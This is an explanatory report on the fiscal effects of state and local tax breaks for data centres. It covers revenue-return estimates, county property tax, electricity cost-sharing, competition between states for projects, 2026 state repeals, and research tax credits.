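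Whether an evaluation implies a gain or a loss for the state depends on its but-for share, the share of investment that would not have happened without the tax break. The two evaluations that use a share of 90% imply a gain, and the two that use a much lower share imply a loss. Both of the 90% shares come from Virginia's 2019 review, and the lower estimates use better data on where companies built. The evidence therefore suggests that state treasuries lose money, although a higher but-for share or revenue that the models leave out could reduce the loss. None of these returns includes local property tax, which can be the largest source of revenue from a data centre.

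### How the industry reads the results

*JLARC Statement*, from the industry's trade association, the Data Center Coalition, described Virginia's 2024 study as further proof that the exemption was effective, and cited 74,000 jobs and $9.1 billion of GDP a year. Both totals describe the whole industry, not the effect of the exemption. The statement did not mention the study's 48-cent figure.

The comparison with other incentives gives the coalition a better argument. By 2025 the auditor was scoring 75 programmes on economic benefits and revenue, and the data-centre exemption was the only tax exemption to get the top score for both, according to Cardinal News, a Virginia news site. Other tax exemptions returned 17 cents per dollar. But the scores are relative, so a programme can get the top score while recovering less than half of the tax it exempts. Grants produced 137 jobs and $15.1 million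 of income per $1 million, more than the exemption did.

Dwayne Yancey, the site's editor, described the income figure in a column as a return of 6.1 to 1 and asked whether Virginia would be wise to give that up, though he acknowledged that the state was still 52 cents short on each dollar. The 6.1 figure can reasonably be used to argue that residents benefit, but it includes wages that workers would have earned anyway on other projects.

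The auditor also offers some support for the industry's claim that exemptions attract data centres. Every major US market is in a state with an exemption or no sales tax, except those in California and northern New Jersey, which are small given how close they are to Silicon Valley and New York's financial companies. Expensive land and electricity could also explain their small size, so this is weak evidence for a but-for share as high as 90%.

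The strongest claim about revenue comes from an Ohio study. The consultancy SRC EvalMetrics, working for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation, used the IMPLAN economic model to estimate that data centres paid $5.2 billion in state and local tax from 2017 to 2024. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts summarises the study's main results as a return of $2.10 for each dollar of forgone revenue and a net gain of $2.7 billion.

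These figures appear to assume a but-for share of 100%, meaning that all the tax data centres paid resulted from the incentives. Dividing the $5.2 billion tax total by $2.10 gives about $2.5 billion of incentives. Subtracting that from the tax total leaves $2.7 billion, which is the gain the study reports.

On the same figures, state and local governments together would have broken even if about 32% of the data centres had come because of the incentives. At 30%, they would have lost about $170 million over the eight years, a small amount compared with the tax involved. If the model's tax estimate is right, Ohio's incentives could have come close to paying for themselves in that period even if most of the data centres would have come anyway.

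The return has probably fallen since then. Ohio gave up $1.6 billion in state sales tax in 2025, nearly two-thirds as much as all state and local incentives over the previous eight years. Even without counting local incentives, data centres would have had to pay about $3.4 billion in state and local tax that year to maintain the $2.10 return. By the study's estimate, they paid a little over $1 billion in 2024.

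## What local budgets gain and what hosting costs

Most state evaluations leave out property tax, which goes mainly to counties, cities and school districts. This revenue can leave a county better off even when the exemption loses money for the state.

### Why a county can profit when its state loses

Virginia's sales tax is 4.3% for the state, 1% for the locality and at least 0.7% for the region, according to *Data Centers in Virginia*. Exempting $1 billion of servers therefore costs the state $43 million and the county $10 million.

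The county then taxes the servers as business property. In Prince William County, in the Washington suburbs, assessors value computer equipment at 50% of its original cost in the first year, according to the county's *2025 Data Center Industry Tax Revenue Report* (2026). At the 2025 rate of $4.15 per $100 of value, $1 billion of servers brings in $20.8 million that year, none of which goes to the state. That is about twice the sales tax the county gave up.

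When the company replaces the servers, the state gives up another $43 million, but the county's valuation goes back up to 50% of the new price. Short-lived AI chips therefore increase both the exemption's cost to the state and the county's income.

The local gain depends heavily on the local tax rate. *Data Centers in Virginia* calculates that counties could collect from $0.4 million to $10.8 million over five years on $150 million of computer equipment. The local share of the exempted sales tax would be $1.5 million in either case. Under the break-even formula, the county with the highest tax would need a but-for share of only 12%, and the one with the lowest would need 79%. Property tax on the building would reduce both percentages.

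### Loudoun County's accounts

Loudoun County, also in the Washington suburbs, has about 200 data centres. They paid the county $733 million in fiscal 2023, 31% of its revenue, according to JLARC. *Data Center Growth and Energy Constraints* (Turner, 2025) puts the fiscal 2025 figure at $895 million, and *Virginia pushes back on data centers* (Sowers, 2026) reports that the county expected $1.3 billion this year.

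Turner, a county supervisor, compares the $895 million with an operating budget of $940 million. That budget must leave out a lot of spending, probably including the county's transfers to its schools, so the comparison overstates how much of the county's spending data centres pay for. *Workloads, Watts, and Where They Land* (Rizer, 2025), a presentation by the county's economic development office, puts data centres' share of general fund revenue at 38%. *FY 2027 Budget* (Loudoun Coalition, 2026), a civic group's summary, puts their share of local taxes, a narrower total, at 45% for fiscal 2027.

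The county has used the money for schools, roads and tax cuts. Its property-tax rate fell from $1.145 per $100 of value in 2016 to $0.805 in 2025, according to Columbia Gorge News. On a $700,000 home, the lower rate saves about $2,400 a year. Rising house prices have offset some of that saving, and Blue Ridge Leader reports that county officials expected the average homeowner's bill to rise by about $141 in 2026.

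Data centres also cost the county little to serve, because their few workers add little traffic to the roads and few children to the schools. Turner says a data centre costs four cents in services for each dollar of tax it pays, compared with about 25 cents for most businesses and about a dollar for homes. The four-cent figure comes from the Northern Virginia Technology Council, an industry association, so it may be too low. But even if the true cost were five times as high, the county would keep 80 cents of each dollar.

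These are total effects, and Loudoun would have collected much of this money without the state's exemption. America Online moved its headquarters there in the 1990s, and the first data centre opened nearly 30 years ago, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026). Virginia did not create the exemption until 2010. At a but-for share of 30%, about $270 million of the $895 million would be due to the exemption. Loudoun's true share could well be lower than the rest of the state's, because its fibre network is so hard to match.

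Sowers reports that opponents say the exemptions cost much more than the property tax data centres generate. The totals partly support this claim. Loudoun and Prince William counties together collected roughly $1.4 billion of this tax in 2025, while the exemption was worth $1.9 billion across Virginia. But other counties collect the tax too, and the comparison doesn't account for the share of data centre investment that would not have happened without the exemption.

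### How much an abatement leaves

Georgia's researchers averaged four campuses around Atlanta to estimate what a "representative" three-building complex pays. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts reports that the complex is worth more than $2 billion and would owe $33.6 million in local property tax without abatements. Local governments abate $5.9 million of that and collect $27.8 million.

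On those figures, the abatement breaks even if about 18% of such projects come because of it. The researchers estimated that 30% come because of the state exemption, so local governments probably gain while the state loses. The local margin is narrower than this comparison suggests, because Georgia's exemption also covers local sales tax. The share of projects that come because of a county's abatement may also differ from the 30% estimated for the state exemption, since a company that has settled on Atlanta can still choose among several counties.

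Tax breaks vary a lot between deals, and some projects receive none. Fulton County's development authority granted Microsoft's $1.8 billion project in Union City a $75 million tax break and estimated that local governments would still collect $198 million, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Data centers promise tax gains for Georgia. But are they delivering?* The tax break is an abatement of 27%.

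In Abilene, Texas, local governments abated most of the tax on an AI campus that the developer Crusoe is building. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) puts the investment at $47 billion and estimates that the campus will pay the city $22.6 million and the county $18.0 million a year for 20 years. These payments total about nine cents a year per $100 invested, compared with up to $1.39 for the Georgia complex. Part of the gap is due to years of depreciation and to school taxes, which the Abilene estimate leaves out. The corporation doesn't say whether its estimate accounts for the abatement, but such low receipts would be hard to explain without one.

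Even so, $22.6 million equals 32% of the property tax in Abilene's budget at the time. A small city can gain a lot from a small fraction of the normal tax on a very large project, which helps explain why its officials accept deals that look poor in percentage terms. Abilene would have gained far more if Crusoe had been willing to build for a smaller abatement.

An abatement can also cover more than the first set of servers. The contract for a data centre in Haskell County, also in Texas, makes servers eligible, including equipment the company adds or upgrades later. A county that signs such terms gives up part of the benefit that Prince William gets from each replacement.

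In Straight Arrow's *The big reason small cities want data centers*, Nathan Jensen, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, says that abatements are "undercutting exactly what you're trying to maximize", because tax revenue is the main thing a data centre offers a town. The objection is weaker for factories, where a town may accept less tax in return for thousands of jobs. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that Microsoft has since announced it will stop seeking local tax breaks.

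### Why the income is uncertain

Tax revenue from servers falls quickly unless companies keep buying new ones. Prince William's assessors value computer equipment at 5% of its original cost once it is five years old, so the $1 billion of servers that brought in $20.8 million in the first year would eventually bring in $2.1 million.

The county's finance staff argue that its income is becoming steadier because companies now keep servers for five or six years instead of three or four. Keeping servers longer should also reduce that income, since they spend more of their lives at the lowest valuation. AI chips may have the opposite effect, because companies replace them sooner.

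Much of the growth in Prince William's income came from raising the tax rate. The county charged $1.25 per $100 of computer equipment until 2019. At that rate, data centres would have paid $66 million on their equipment in 2025 instead of $218 million. The county has raised the rate again, to $4.50 for 2026. A company can't easily move a finished building to avoid the tax, but it may put its next one elsewhere.

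Land values could fall even faster than server values. Prince William County assessed its data-centre real estate at $22.1 billion in 2025, of which $5.2 billion was undeveloped land. Turner says such land sells for $2 million to $3 million an acre in Loudoun, about ten times the price of other land. If companies stopped planning new sites, most of that premium could disappear even if all existing data centres stayed open.

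Loudoun overestimated its revenue one year because grid problems slowed equipment upgrades, and underestimated it the next, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia's Loudoun County considers revenue stabilization fund*. The county now has a reserve with a target of 10% of its annual property tax from data centres. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* reports that the county had put in $80 million by fiscal 2025 and planned to add $47.7 million. A reserve of that size could cover one bad forecast but not a lasting decline in revenue.

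Loudoun is also putting more local tax revenue into construction projects instead of borrowing. Its six-year plan uses $1.25 billion of it, up from $903 million in the plan adopted two years earlier, according to the Loudoun Coalition. This is a sensible use of uncertain revenue, because a county can postpone a road more easily than it can dismiss teachers.

Newer data-centre markets have yet to receive much of their promised income. In Fayette County, Georgia, a multibillion-dollar campus owned by the developer QTS pays $1.2 million in property tax, and the head of the county's development authority expects residents to start seeing the benefit in 2027 or 2028. Critics in nearby Fulton County say that assessors undervalue data centres. The county values another QTS campus, which the company has described as a multibillion-dollar investment, at about $223 million. Fulton's chief appraiser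 replies that the county's commercial valuations meet state standards.

State school funding rules can also reduce a county's gain. Virginia divides school costs between the state and each locality using an index of the locality's ability to pay, as the Virginia Department of Planning and Budget's *State Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026) explains. Suppose a county's schools cost $200 million and data centres raise its share of the cost from 40% to 45%. The county then pays $10 million more and the state $10 million less. If the data centres bring in $30 million of local tax, the county's net gain is $20 million.

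Virginia's school funding index counts real estate values but not the tax that counties collect on servers. A 2026 bill would have required officials to include all local revenue from data centres in the index, but it failed in the House of Delegates in February, according to LegiList's *Local composite index school funding formula; data center revenue* (2026). The server tax therefore does not reduce school aid to Loudoun and Prince William.

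Taxing electricity gives a steadier income, because a data centre's power use doesn't depreciate. De Soto, a Kansas town of 7,000 people, is offering a developer a ten-year property-tax abatement. The mayor still expects about $10 million a year from a fee and a sales tax on the site's electricity, which is more than the city's $8.8 million budget. That income depends on the 600-megawatt project going ahead and using as much power as its developer plans.

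Virginia adopted the same idea at state level in 2026. It kept its sales-tax exemption but approved a tax on data centres' electricity use, according to Taylor (2026) in *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*. The rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to *Virginia Should Not Balance Its Budget on One Industry* by Howard, who heads Loudoun's chamber of commerce and opposes the tax. At that rate, a data centre drawing 100 megawatts all year would pay about $9.6 million.

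### When cheap power is a subsidy

A data centre receives an electricity subsidy if it pays less for power than the cost it adds to the system. Large customers are cheaper to serve than households because they take power at high voltage and use it steadily, so the lower price they often pay per kilowatt-hour is not in itself a subsidy.

Suppose a utility has 9,000 megawatts of demand and spends $900 million a year on its power stations and grid, not counting fuel. It spreads these costs equally across every megawatt of demand. Data centres then add 1,000 megawatts. The utility may have enough spare capacity to serve them, or it may have to build more, which adds $200 million a year to its costs.

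| Case | Total cost | Data centres pay | Other customers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centres | $900 million | – | $900 million |
| Spare capacity | $900 million | $90 million | $810 million |
| New construction | $1,100 million | $110 million | $990 million |

If the utility has spare capacity, the data centres take over part of a fixed cost, and other customers save $90 million. That would fit the lower residential prices that *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* found. If the utility has to build more capacity, the data centres cause $200 million of new costs but pay only $110 million. Other customers pay the remaining $90 million, even though everyone pays the same rate. This hidden subsidy doesn't appear in any government's budget.

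Scale is a stronger reason for a separate rule than unpaid costs, since utilities also rarely charge the residents of a new housing estate the full cost of the power station they make necessary. A single AI campus can need as much power as a city, and its owner may cancel the project after the utility has started building.

*Data Centers in Virginia* cites a study for the state's auditor which found that data centres were paying their full share of costs under current rates. The auditor still expected growing demand to raise costs for everyone, adding $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household bill at the utility Dominion Energy by 2040. Households can pay more even when costs are divided fairly, because the total rises. Many Dominion customers also live outside Loudoun and Prince William, so they would pay higher bills without getting lower property taxes.

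### What household bills show so far

The increase is hard to find in past bills. *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026), by Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University for the New Jersey State Policy Lab, describes a study of household electricity bills in 24 states from 2014 to 2024. The study compared bills in ZIP codes before and after a data centre opened with bills in ZIP codes that had none.

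| Comparison | Difference in monthly bill |
|---|---|
| All ZIP codes | +$2.09, borderline significance |
| Adjusted for household income | +$1.84, not significant |
| ZIP codes with similar earlier bills | +$0.90, not significant |
| Utilities, counted equally | +$0.35, not significant |
| Utilities, weighted by households | −$2.00, not significant |

The average bill was about $164, so even the largest estimate is an increase of only 1.3%. The utility comparisons matter most because regulators usually set rates for a utility's whole territory, so two neighbouring ZIP codes would share any increase and a comparison between them would miss it. Some estimates turned positive four or five years after an opening, which is about how long new construction costs can take to reach bills, but this pattern was not clear in the utility comparisons.

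This is good evidence that the data centres of the past decade did not cause large local increases. It is much weaker evidence about AI campuses, most of which opened too late to be in the sample or are too large to resemble it. The county studies, which measured prices rather than bills, also differ on the direction of the effect.

A comparison of utilities also cannot detect a cost that they all share. New Jersey and Virginia belong to PJM, a wholesale power market covering all or part of 13 states. PJM pays power stations to be available when demand is high, and the price in much of the region rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day for 2025/26. If a utility passed on the whole increase, a household that draws two kilowatts at those times would pay about $15 more a month, seven times the study's largest estimate. Data centres, tighter supply and changes to the market's rules all contributed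 to the increase, and Garimella's study does not separate out the data centres' share.

Regulators can reduce the hidden subsidy by putting data centres in a separate customer class and charging them for the construction they make necessary. Deposits and minimum payments also protect households if a project shrinks or never opens. The risk is greatest for small electricity cooperatives, which are owned by their customers. *Data Centers in Virginia* warns that one large unpaid bill could bankrupt a cooperative.

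### Water, pipes and neighbours

The question of who pays for new capacity also applies to water. Most of Virginia's data centres use no more water than a large office building, but a few use far more. Their water use depends mainly on their size and how they cool their equipment. If a town enlarges its pipes or treatment works for a data centre and recovers the cost from all its customers, the company receives a further subsidy. Some towns get the company to pay instead. Meta put $11 million into water infrastructure in Altoona, Iowa, and De Soto is seeking $10 million from its developer.

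Noise and lost views are harder to charge for. About a third of Virginia's data centres are near homes, and some neighbours say the constant low hum affects their well-being, though most sites draw no complaints. At a county open house in Loudoun, Debbie Neuhaus-Palmer, a retired teacher, told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax if that would stop the data centres. That is more than half of what the lower tax rate saves on a $700,000 home, though one resident's answer is not an estimate of the total cost.

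## Competition between governments, and who keeps the subsidy

A state or county that gains from a data centre may do so at another's expense. Governments bid against each other for the same projects, which affects where companies build and how much of the tax revenue the winning government keeps.

### Why each state bids

Suppose a company will build one data centre in either State A or State B. The two sites suit it equally well, and it will pay the host $50 million in tax over the data centre's life. If neither state offers a subsidy, each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect $25 million in tax on average. The table shows what each state can expect if both are able to offer a $20 million tax break.

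| | B offers nothing | B offers $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| A offers nothing | A $25 million, B $25 million | A nothing, B $30 million |
| A offers $20 million | A $30 million, B nothing | A $15 million, B $15 million |

State A does better by offering the tax break whatever State B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore offer it and expect $15 million each. If neither offered it, the company would still build one data centre, and each state would expect $25 million.

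The states can keep outbidding each other past $20 million until the subsidy equals the whole $50 million in tax, unless one of them has a better site. If building in A costs the company $10 million less, B can still bid up to $50 million, so A has to offer just over $40 million to win. The company gets $40 million of the tax, and A keeps $10 million, the value of its advantage.

In this example, the but-for share is 100% for A, because A would lose the project if it withdrew its offer, but zero for the country. A state can therefore be right that its subsidy won a project even though the subsidy added nothing to national investment.

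Tax exemptions for data centres can cost states even more than an auction would. A state bidding for one company can stop raising its offer once it has beaten its rival's. But an exemption set in law is open to every company that qualifies, so the state gives the full amount even to companies that no other state could have won.

### When bidding puts a project in a better place

The best defence of bidding is that some places gain more from a project than others. Suppose that State B has high unemployment and values the data centre at $70 million, while A still values it at $50 million and has the cheaper site. Without subsidies, the company builds in A. With subsidies, A bids up to $50 million, and B wins by offering just over $60 million, enough to match A's bid and cover the extra $10 million of costs in B.

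The project is worth $20 million more in B and costs $10 million more to build there, so the move produces a total gain of $10 million. But the two states together keep only $10 million, down from $50 million, while the company is $50 million better off.

Slattery (2025), in *Bidding for Firms*, estimated how often this happens. In a summary for Microeconomic Insights, a research digest, Slattery describes a data set of about 400 deals between states and individual companies from 2002 to 2017. The model treats each deal as an English auction, in which bids rise until one bidder is left:

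winning subsidy = runner-up's offer + extra profit the company would make at the runner-up's site

In the example, that is $50 million plus $10 million. By comparing deals, Slattery estimated how much companies value each feature of a place. A state with a corporate tax rate one percentage point higher has to offer an average-sized manufacturer $11 million more. A place where the share of graduates is six percentage points higher can offer a high-tech manufacturer $36 million less.

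Slattery then simulated a ban on these deals. About half of the companies would choose somewhere else, generally where they would make more profit but the state would value them slightly less. The combined value to companies and states would fall by about 4%. Bidding therefore sends some projects to places where they create more combined value, but the states as a group lose money on it. They spent more than $40 billion on the deals and gained about $13 billion in value, a net loss of roughly $27 billion.

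Even the 4% gain is uncertain. Slattery put it at 30% in one draft and 3% in the draft of December 2022. Allowing for the consultants that companies hire to run these contests cuts the published figure to 1.2%, and slight over-optimism by the states would remove the rest. Over-optimism is likely, since Slattery and Zidar found little growth outside the subsidised industries. The method also depends on knowing the true runner-up, and Patrick showed that published lists often get this wrong.

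Data centres employ too few people to reduce unemployment much, so the case for bidding for them has to rest on tax revenue. An extra $20 million a year would probably matter more to Abilene than to Loudoun County. But governments bid by giving up tax revenue, so the places that need it most may keep the least. Slattery adds that companies rarely consider the most distressed places.

### What an end to competition would change

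*A quantitative analysis of subsidy competition in the U.S.* (Ferrari and Ossa, 2023) studied the standard subsidies open to most medium-sized and larger companies, rather than individual deals. In its model of 48 states, companies and consumers benefit from being close to producers because transporting goods is expensive. Each state can attract companies by taxing local workers to pay part of the companies' costs.

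| Case | Average subsidy per state | Effect on real income |
|---|---|---|
| One state chooses its best subsidy and the others do not respond | $14.9 billion | +2.2% in that state, −0.2% on average in the others |
| Every state responds | $9.9 billion | −1.3% nationally |
| Every state ends its subsidies | None | +0.002% nationally |

State and local governments have a strong incentive to subsidise companies. A full subsidy war between them would cost about $475 billion a year, ten times what they actually spent in 2015. Ending subsidies at the 2015 level would gain almost nothing, because they are too small to move much economic activity to the wrong place.

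Subsidies can still do harm that the model does not count as a loss. It assumes that every household owns an equal share of the country's capital, so money that passes from taxpayers to shareholders leaves the total unchanged. The result also depends on what other policies are in place. Companies with some market power charge more than their costs, so the economy produces too little. In their main results, Ferrari and Ossa assume that a federal subsidy already corrects this. Without that correction, they find that a subsidy war would benefit every state, although they warn against treating this as a recommendation.

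The 2.2% gain for a state acting alone probably does not apply to data centres, because it comes largely from cheaper access to local goods. A company in Virginia can buy computing from a data centre in Iowa without paying to ship anything.

Differences in tax can also lead companies to build in places where their costs are higher. Suppose a data centre would cost $950 million before tax in one state and $970 million in another. If the first state charges $60 million in tax and the second charges $20 million, the company will save $20 million by building in the second. The country will have used $20 million more in land, labour and materials than it needed to.

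Fajgelbaum, Morales and colleagues (2019), in *State Taxes and Spatial Misallocation*, estimated how much workers nationwide lose because states set different tax rates. They used more than 350 changes in state tax rates between 1980 and 2010 to measure how workers and companies respond, then simulated giving every state the same rates. Workers would be 0.6% better off if each state's spending stayed the same, and 1.2% better off if spending changed with revenue. The study covers general sales, income and corporate taxes and does not model governments bidding against one another.

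This result is a reason to be cautious about repealing every data-centre exemption. Most states with a sales tax now exempt the equipment, so the tax on it differs little from place to place. If they all repealed their exemptions, a company would pay about 10% sales tax on the equipment in Louisiana and nothing in Oregon. States would collect more, but tax would have more influence on where companies build.

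A state can limit competition between its own counties without waiting for other states to agree. Mast (2020), in *Race to the Bottom?*, studied the property-tax breaks that local development agencies in New York State grant to individual companies. According to a summary in NBER's *Economic Effects of State Business Taxation* (2017), he compared towns with more or fewer counties nearby, because a company near several counties has more governments to play against each other. Towns that faced more competition granted larger tax breaks.

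Mast then modelled a rule restricting which levels of government could offer tax breaks. In the model, total exemptions fell by 30%, but companies located in nearly the same places. If the same held for the representative data-centre complex near Atlanta, local governments would give up about $1.8 million less in tax each year and probably still have the complex. The 30% estimate may not transfer exactly, but the reasoning should apply wherever a company has chosen a region and is comparing neighbouring counties.

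Mast's finding is consistent with Slattery's estimate that half of companies would move. Nearby counties offer similar labour, power and roads, so their tax breaks mostly cancel out. States differ more, and Slattery's simulation removes all their individual deals.

### How owners, workers and landowners divide a tax cut

A company may not keep all of the subsidy a state gives it. If lower taxes attract more companies, those companies compete for workers and land, which raises wages and rents. Suárez Serrato and Zidar estimated in 2016 how the benefit of lower taxes is divided among companies, workers and landowners, using changes in state corporate tax rates and in the rules that determine how much of a company's profit each state may tax.

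Malgouyres, Mayer and Mazet-Sonilhac (2023) found two errors in *Who Benefits from State Corporate Tax Cuts?* One was that its model ignored the less productive companies that a tax cut also attracts. Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2023) accepted both points and corrected their estimates, and Suárez Serrato and Zidar (2024) added evidence from company records.

| Estimate | Owners | Workers | Landowners |
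|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2016 | About 40% | 30–35% | 25–30% |
| Malgouyres and colleagues, 2023 | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| Corrected, 2023 | 38% | 35% | 27% |
| Updated, 2024 | About 50% | 25–40% | 10–25% |

In the corrected version, a tax cut that lets companies keep 1% more of their profits raises owners' profits by 0.96%, workers' incomes after housing costs by 0.88%, and rents by 0.68%. The table weights these three percentages equally and shows each as a share of their total, so its figures are not shares of each dollar. The margins of error are also very wide. For the owners' corrected share of 38%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 74%.

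Data-centre owners probably keep a larger share of the subsidy than these averages, since their sites employ few people and so do little to raise wages. But where power and land are scarce, some of the subsidy goes to whoever already owns a site with a grid connection. Data-centre land in Loudoun County already sells at a large premium, and a more generous exemption would let companies bid even more for it.

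### Is the exemption just good tax design?

Another defence of the exemption, which does not depend on jobs, is that it avoids charging tax on tax. Suppose a cloud company pays 6% sales tax on $100 million of servers. It will try to recover the $6 million from the shops that rent its computing. The shops then raise their prices, and their customers pay sales tax on the higher amount. The more businesses a product passes through, the more of this hidden tax its price includes.

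Countries with a value-added tax avoid the problem by refunding the tax that businesses pay on their purchases. On this view, a sales-tax exemption for servers corrects a flaw in the tax and makes sense even if every data centre would have been built there without it.

The principle is right, but it applies to every business. Virginia's exemption requires an investment of at least $150 million, so an accounting firm that buys its own servers pays the tax, while a large cloud company competing for its business does not. This gives firms a tax reason to rent computing from a large data centre, even when running their own servers would otherwise be cheaper. A neutral rule would exempt both the accounting firm and the cloud company.

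Some supporters of lower business taxes share this objection. In an op-ed about Amazon's plan for a New York headquarters, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked "why not improve the rules for everyone?" The objection is weaker in states such as Georgia that already exempt factory machinery, because data centres there are treated more like manufacturers.

The comparison with a value-added tax is also incomplete because governments that refund tax on equipment still tax the final sale, while many US states do not tax cloud computing or online advertising. These states may therefore collect sales tax on neither the servers nor the services that run on them. A state could follow the principle more closely by exempting all business equipment and taxing digital services sold to its residents, though the exemption would cost it far more revenue.

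Anyone who defends the exemption as tax design, on the grounds that servers should never have been taxed, should not also count data-centre jobs as its return. On that view, the state is not buying anything when it removes the tax.

### Why politicians like to announce deals

A subsidy can help the governor who grants it even when it is a poor deal for the state. In *Incentives to Pander* (2018), the political scientists Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky argue that voters can see a new project but cannot tell whether it would have come without a subsidy, so offering an incentive lets a politician claim credit for it. In survey experiments, voters also judged a governor less harshly for losing an investment if the governor had offered an incentive. They found that cities with elected mayors tended to offer larger incentives than cities run by appointed managers.

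Governors who can run again are willing to pay 20% more for an average manufacturing plant than governors barred by term limits, according to slides for Slattery's *The Political Economy of Subsidy-Giving*. This fits Jensen and Malesky's argument, though the two groups may differ in ways other than whether they face an election.

A governor's campaign can raise the subsidy that another state has to offer. In the earlier example, both states value the data centre at $50 million and A has a $10 million advantage. If the campaign makes B's governor willing to pay 20% more than that value, B bids up to $60 million. A then has to offer $50 million to win, which is all the data centre is worth to it, so A gains nothing.

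Sales-tax exemptions are also politically attractive. The governor can announce each project when the company chooses a site, but the lost revenue does not show up until years later. The legislature also does not have to vote on the exemption for each project.

### What states did in 2026

These incentives weakened in 2026 as exemptions became more expensive and residents objected to data centres. Most states with data-centre incentives considered rolling them back, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Data Center Tax Incentives & Investment Strategies*. The models suggest that any state would find it difficult to roll them back alone.

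Virginia's Senate wanted to repeal the exemption, but Governor Abigail Spanberger and Democrats in the House of Delegates argued that repeal would amount to breaking a contract and could harm the state's reputation with business. The dispute nearly shut down the state government. In June, legislators kept the exemption and agreed on the electricity tax as a compromise. The tax is temporary and capped, and should cost the industry about $600 million a year (Aton, 2026, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*).

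The tax would recover roughly 30% of the exemption's value. As with local taxes on servers, the main risk is losing future sites rather than existing ones, so the long-term effect depends on how long the tax lasts and what other states charge. Virginia also still offers the exemption to new companies, even though state evaluations estimate that it returns well under a dollar in revenue for each dollar exempted.

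Maine went furthest by barring data centres from state incentives. Its ban is a weak test of what happens when a state stops competing, because Maine had few data centres to lose. Arizona has a much larger industry, and its legislature was more cautious. The state's budget freezes the sales-tax exemption through 2029 (Priest, 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). Like the pauses in Ohio, Illinois and Massachusetts, the freeze lets the state restore the exemption if companies go elsewhere.

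Pennsylvania's House voted in June to revoke the exemption, with support from both parties, but the change also needed the state Senate's approval to become law. Kyle Mullins, a Democratic representative, said that developers had proposed 16 data centres in his home county alone, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *State House votes to revoke tax break for data center industry* (2026). A state with so many proposals can lose some of them without much harm, particularly if it lacks the electricity to supply them all.

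The Washington governor's plan to end the state's last exemption still needs the legislature's approval. Robinson reports that it would also forbid state and local agencies to sign non-disclosure agreements about data-centre projects. This could affect bidding as well as transparency, because companies have less power to exaggerate a rival government's offer if officials can share information with each other.

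Collins (2026), in *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*, reports that repeal could raise the cost of new data centres by upwards of 7%. A company can avoid that increase by building in a state that still has an exemption, but when many states repeal at once it has fewer places to go, so each state risks losing less investment. Although states did not coordinate their restrictions in 2026, the spread of those restrictions may therefore have made further cuts easier.

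A lasting truce would be harder to arrange. In Slattery's simulation of a ban, many Midwestern and Southern states lose most of the companies they had won with subsidies, so they would have a strong reason to refuse a truce or break it. Virginia and Texas keep all of theirs or gain more. Data centres may follow a different pattern from the plants and offices Slattery studied, but both states have large markets that would still attract companies if nobody offered an exemption.

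Texas must now decide whether to act without such an agreement. According to Cobler and Mahajan, its exemption is on course to become the most expensive of its kind in the country. Williams (2026) reports in *Texas leaders question data center tax breaks* that lawmakers are reconsidering it. The legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027. If it repeals the exemption, companies will still be able to buy servers tax-free in neighbouring Louisiana.

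## Research subsidies and direct support for AI developers

When governments compete for a data centre, their subsidies largely determine which state gets it, whereas people everywhere can use the results of research. In principle, this gives governments a better reason to subsidise companies that develop AI than to subsidise data centres.

### Why research is a special case

Server owners charge for their machines' limited capacity, but anyone who learns of a better way to train an AI model can use it without taking it away from the company that found it. Stanford GSB's *The Five Best Policies to Promote Innovation* explains that a company bears all the costs of developing an invention, while competitors get some of the benefits by imitating it or waiting for the patent to expire. Companies therefore do less research than would be best for the economy as a whole.

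The gap appears to be large. Typical estimates put the return to the company at 7% to 15% a year and the return to society at 30% to 50%, according to a survey that Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022) cite in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*

Suppose a research project would cost a company $100 million. The company expects to earn $90 million from it, and other people would gain another $60 million. The company won't do the research, although it is worth $50 million more than it costs. A grant of just over $10 million would make the project profitable for the company. But if the company expected to earn $110 million, it would go ahead anyway, and the public would gain nothing from the grant. The but-for share matters for research too, but each additional project can be worth much more to people outside the company.

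### A British tax credit

The best evidence on research tax credits comes from a change Britain made in August 2008, when the government doubled the asset limit for its more generous scheme from €43 million to €86 million. For every £100 spent on research, a company in the scheme could deduct £175 from its taxable profit, compared with £130 for a larger company. Companies in the scheme could also claim cash if they were making a loss.

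Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared companies whose 2007 assets were just below the new limit with companies just above it. They found no sign that companies had kept their 2007 assets down to qualify, which would have biased the comparison.

Patenting rose by about 76% among companies below the limit, and the effect lasted for up to seven years. The patents matter as evidence of real research because a company can claim more relief by relabelling ordinary spending as research. A Chinese study that the economists cite found that relabelling accounted for about 30% of the increase in reported research there.

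The gains came only from companies in industries that hold little cash. As with Britain's regional grants, the money seems to have mattered most to companies that struggled to raise it elsewhere. Borrowing to fund research is hard because lenders find the work difficult to assess and a company cannot offer its scientists as collateral.

The economists used these results to estimate how much research the tax relief produced each year from 2006 to 2011:

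| | Smaller companies | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the government | £302 million | £660 million |
| Additional research | £992 million | £1,258 million |
| Additional research per pound of relief | £3.28 | £1.91 |

As a rough calculation, suppose the government eventually collects a third of any additional income as tax. Each pound of research would then have to create income with a present value of 91p to repay the relief for smaller companies, and £1.57 for large ones. If research returned 30% to society in its first year and that return then faded by 15% a year, each pound would create £1.50 at a discount rate of 5%. With a first-year return of 50%, it would create £2.50.

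On these assumptions, a research credit for small companies could well pay for itself, while one for large companies might or might not. Both results probably overstate the British treasury's return, because some of the income would be earned in other countries.

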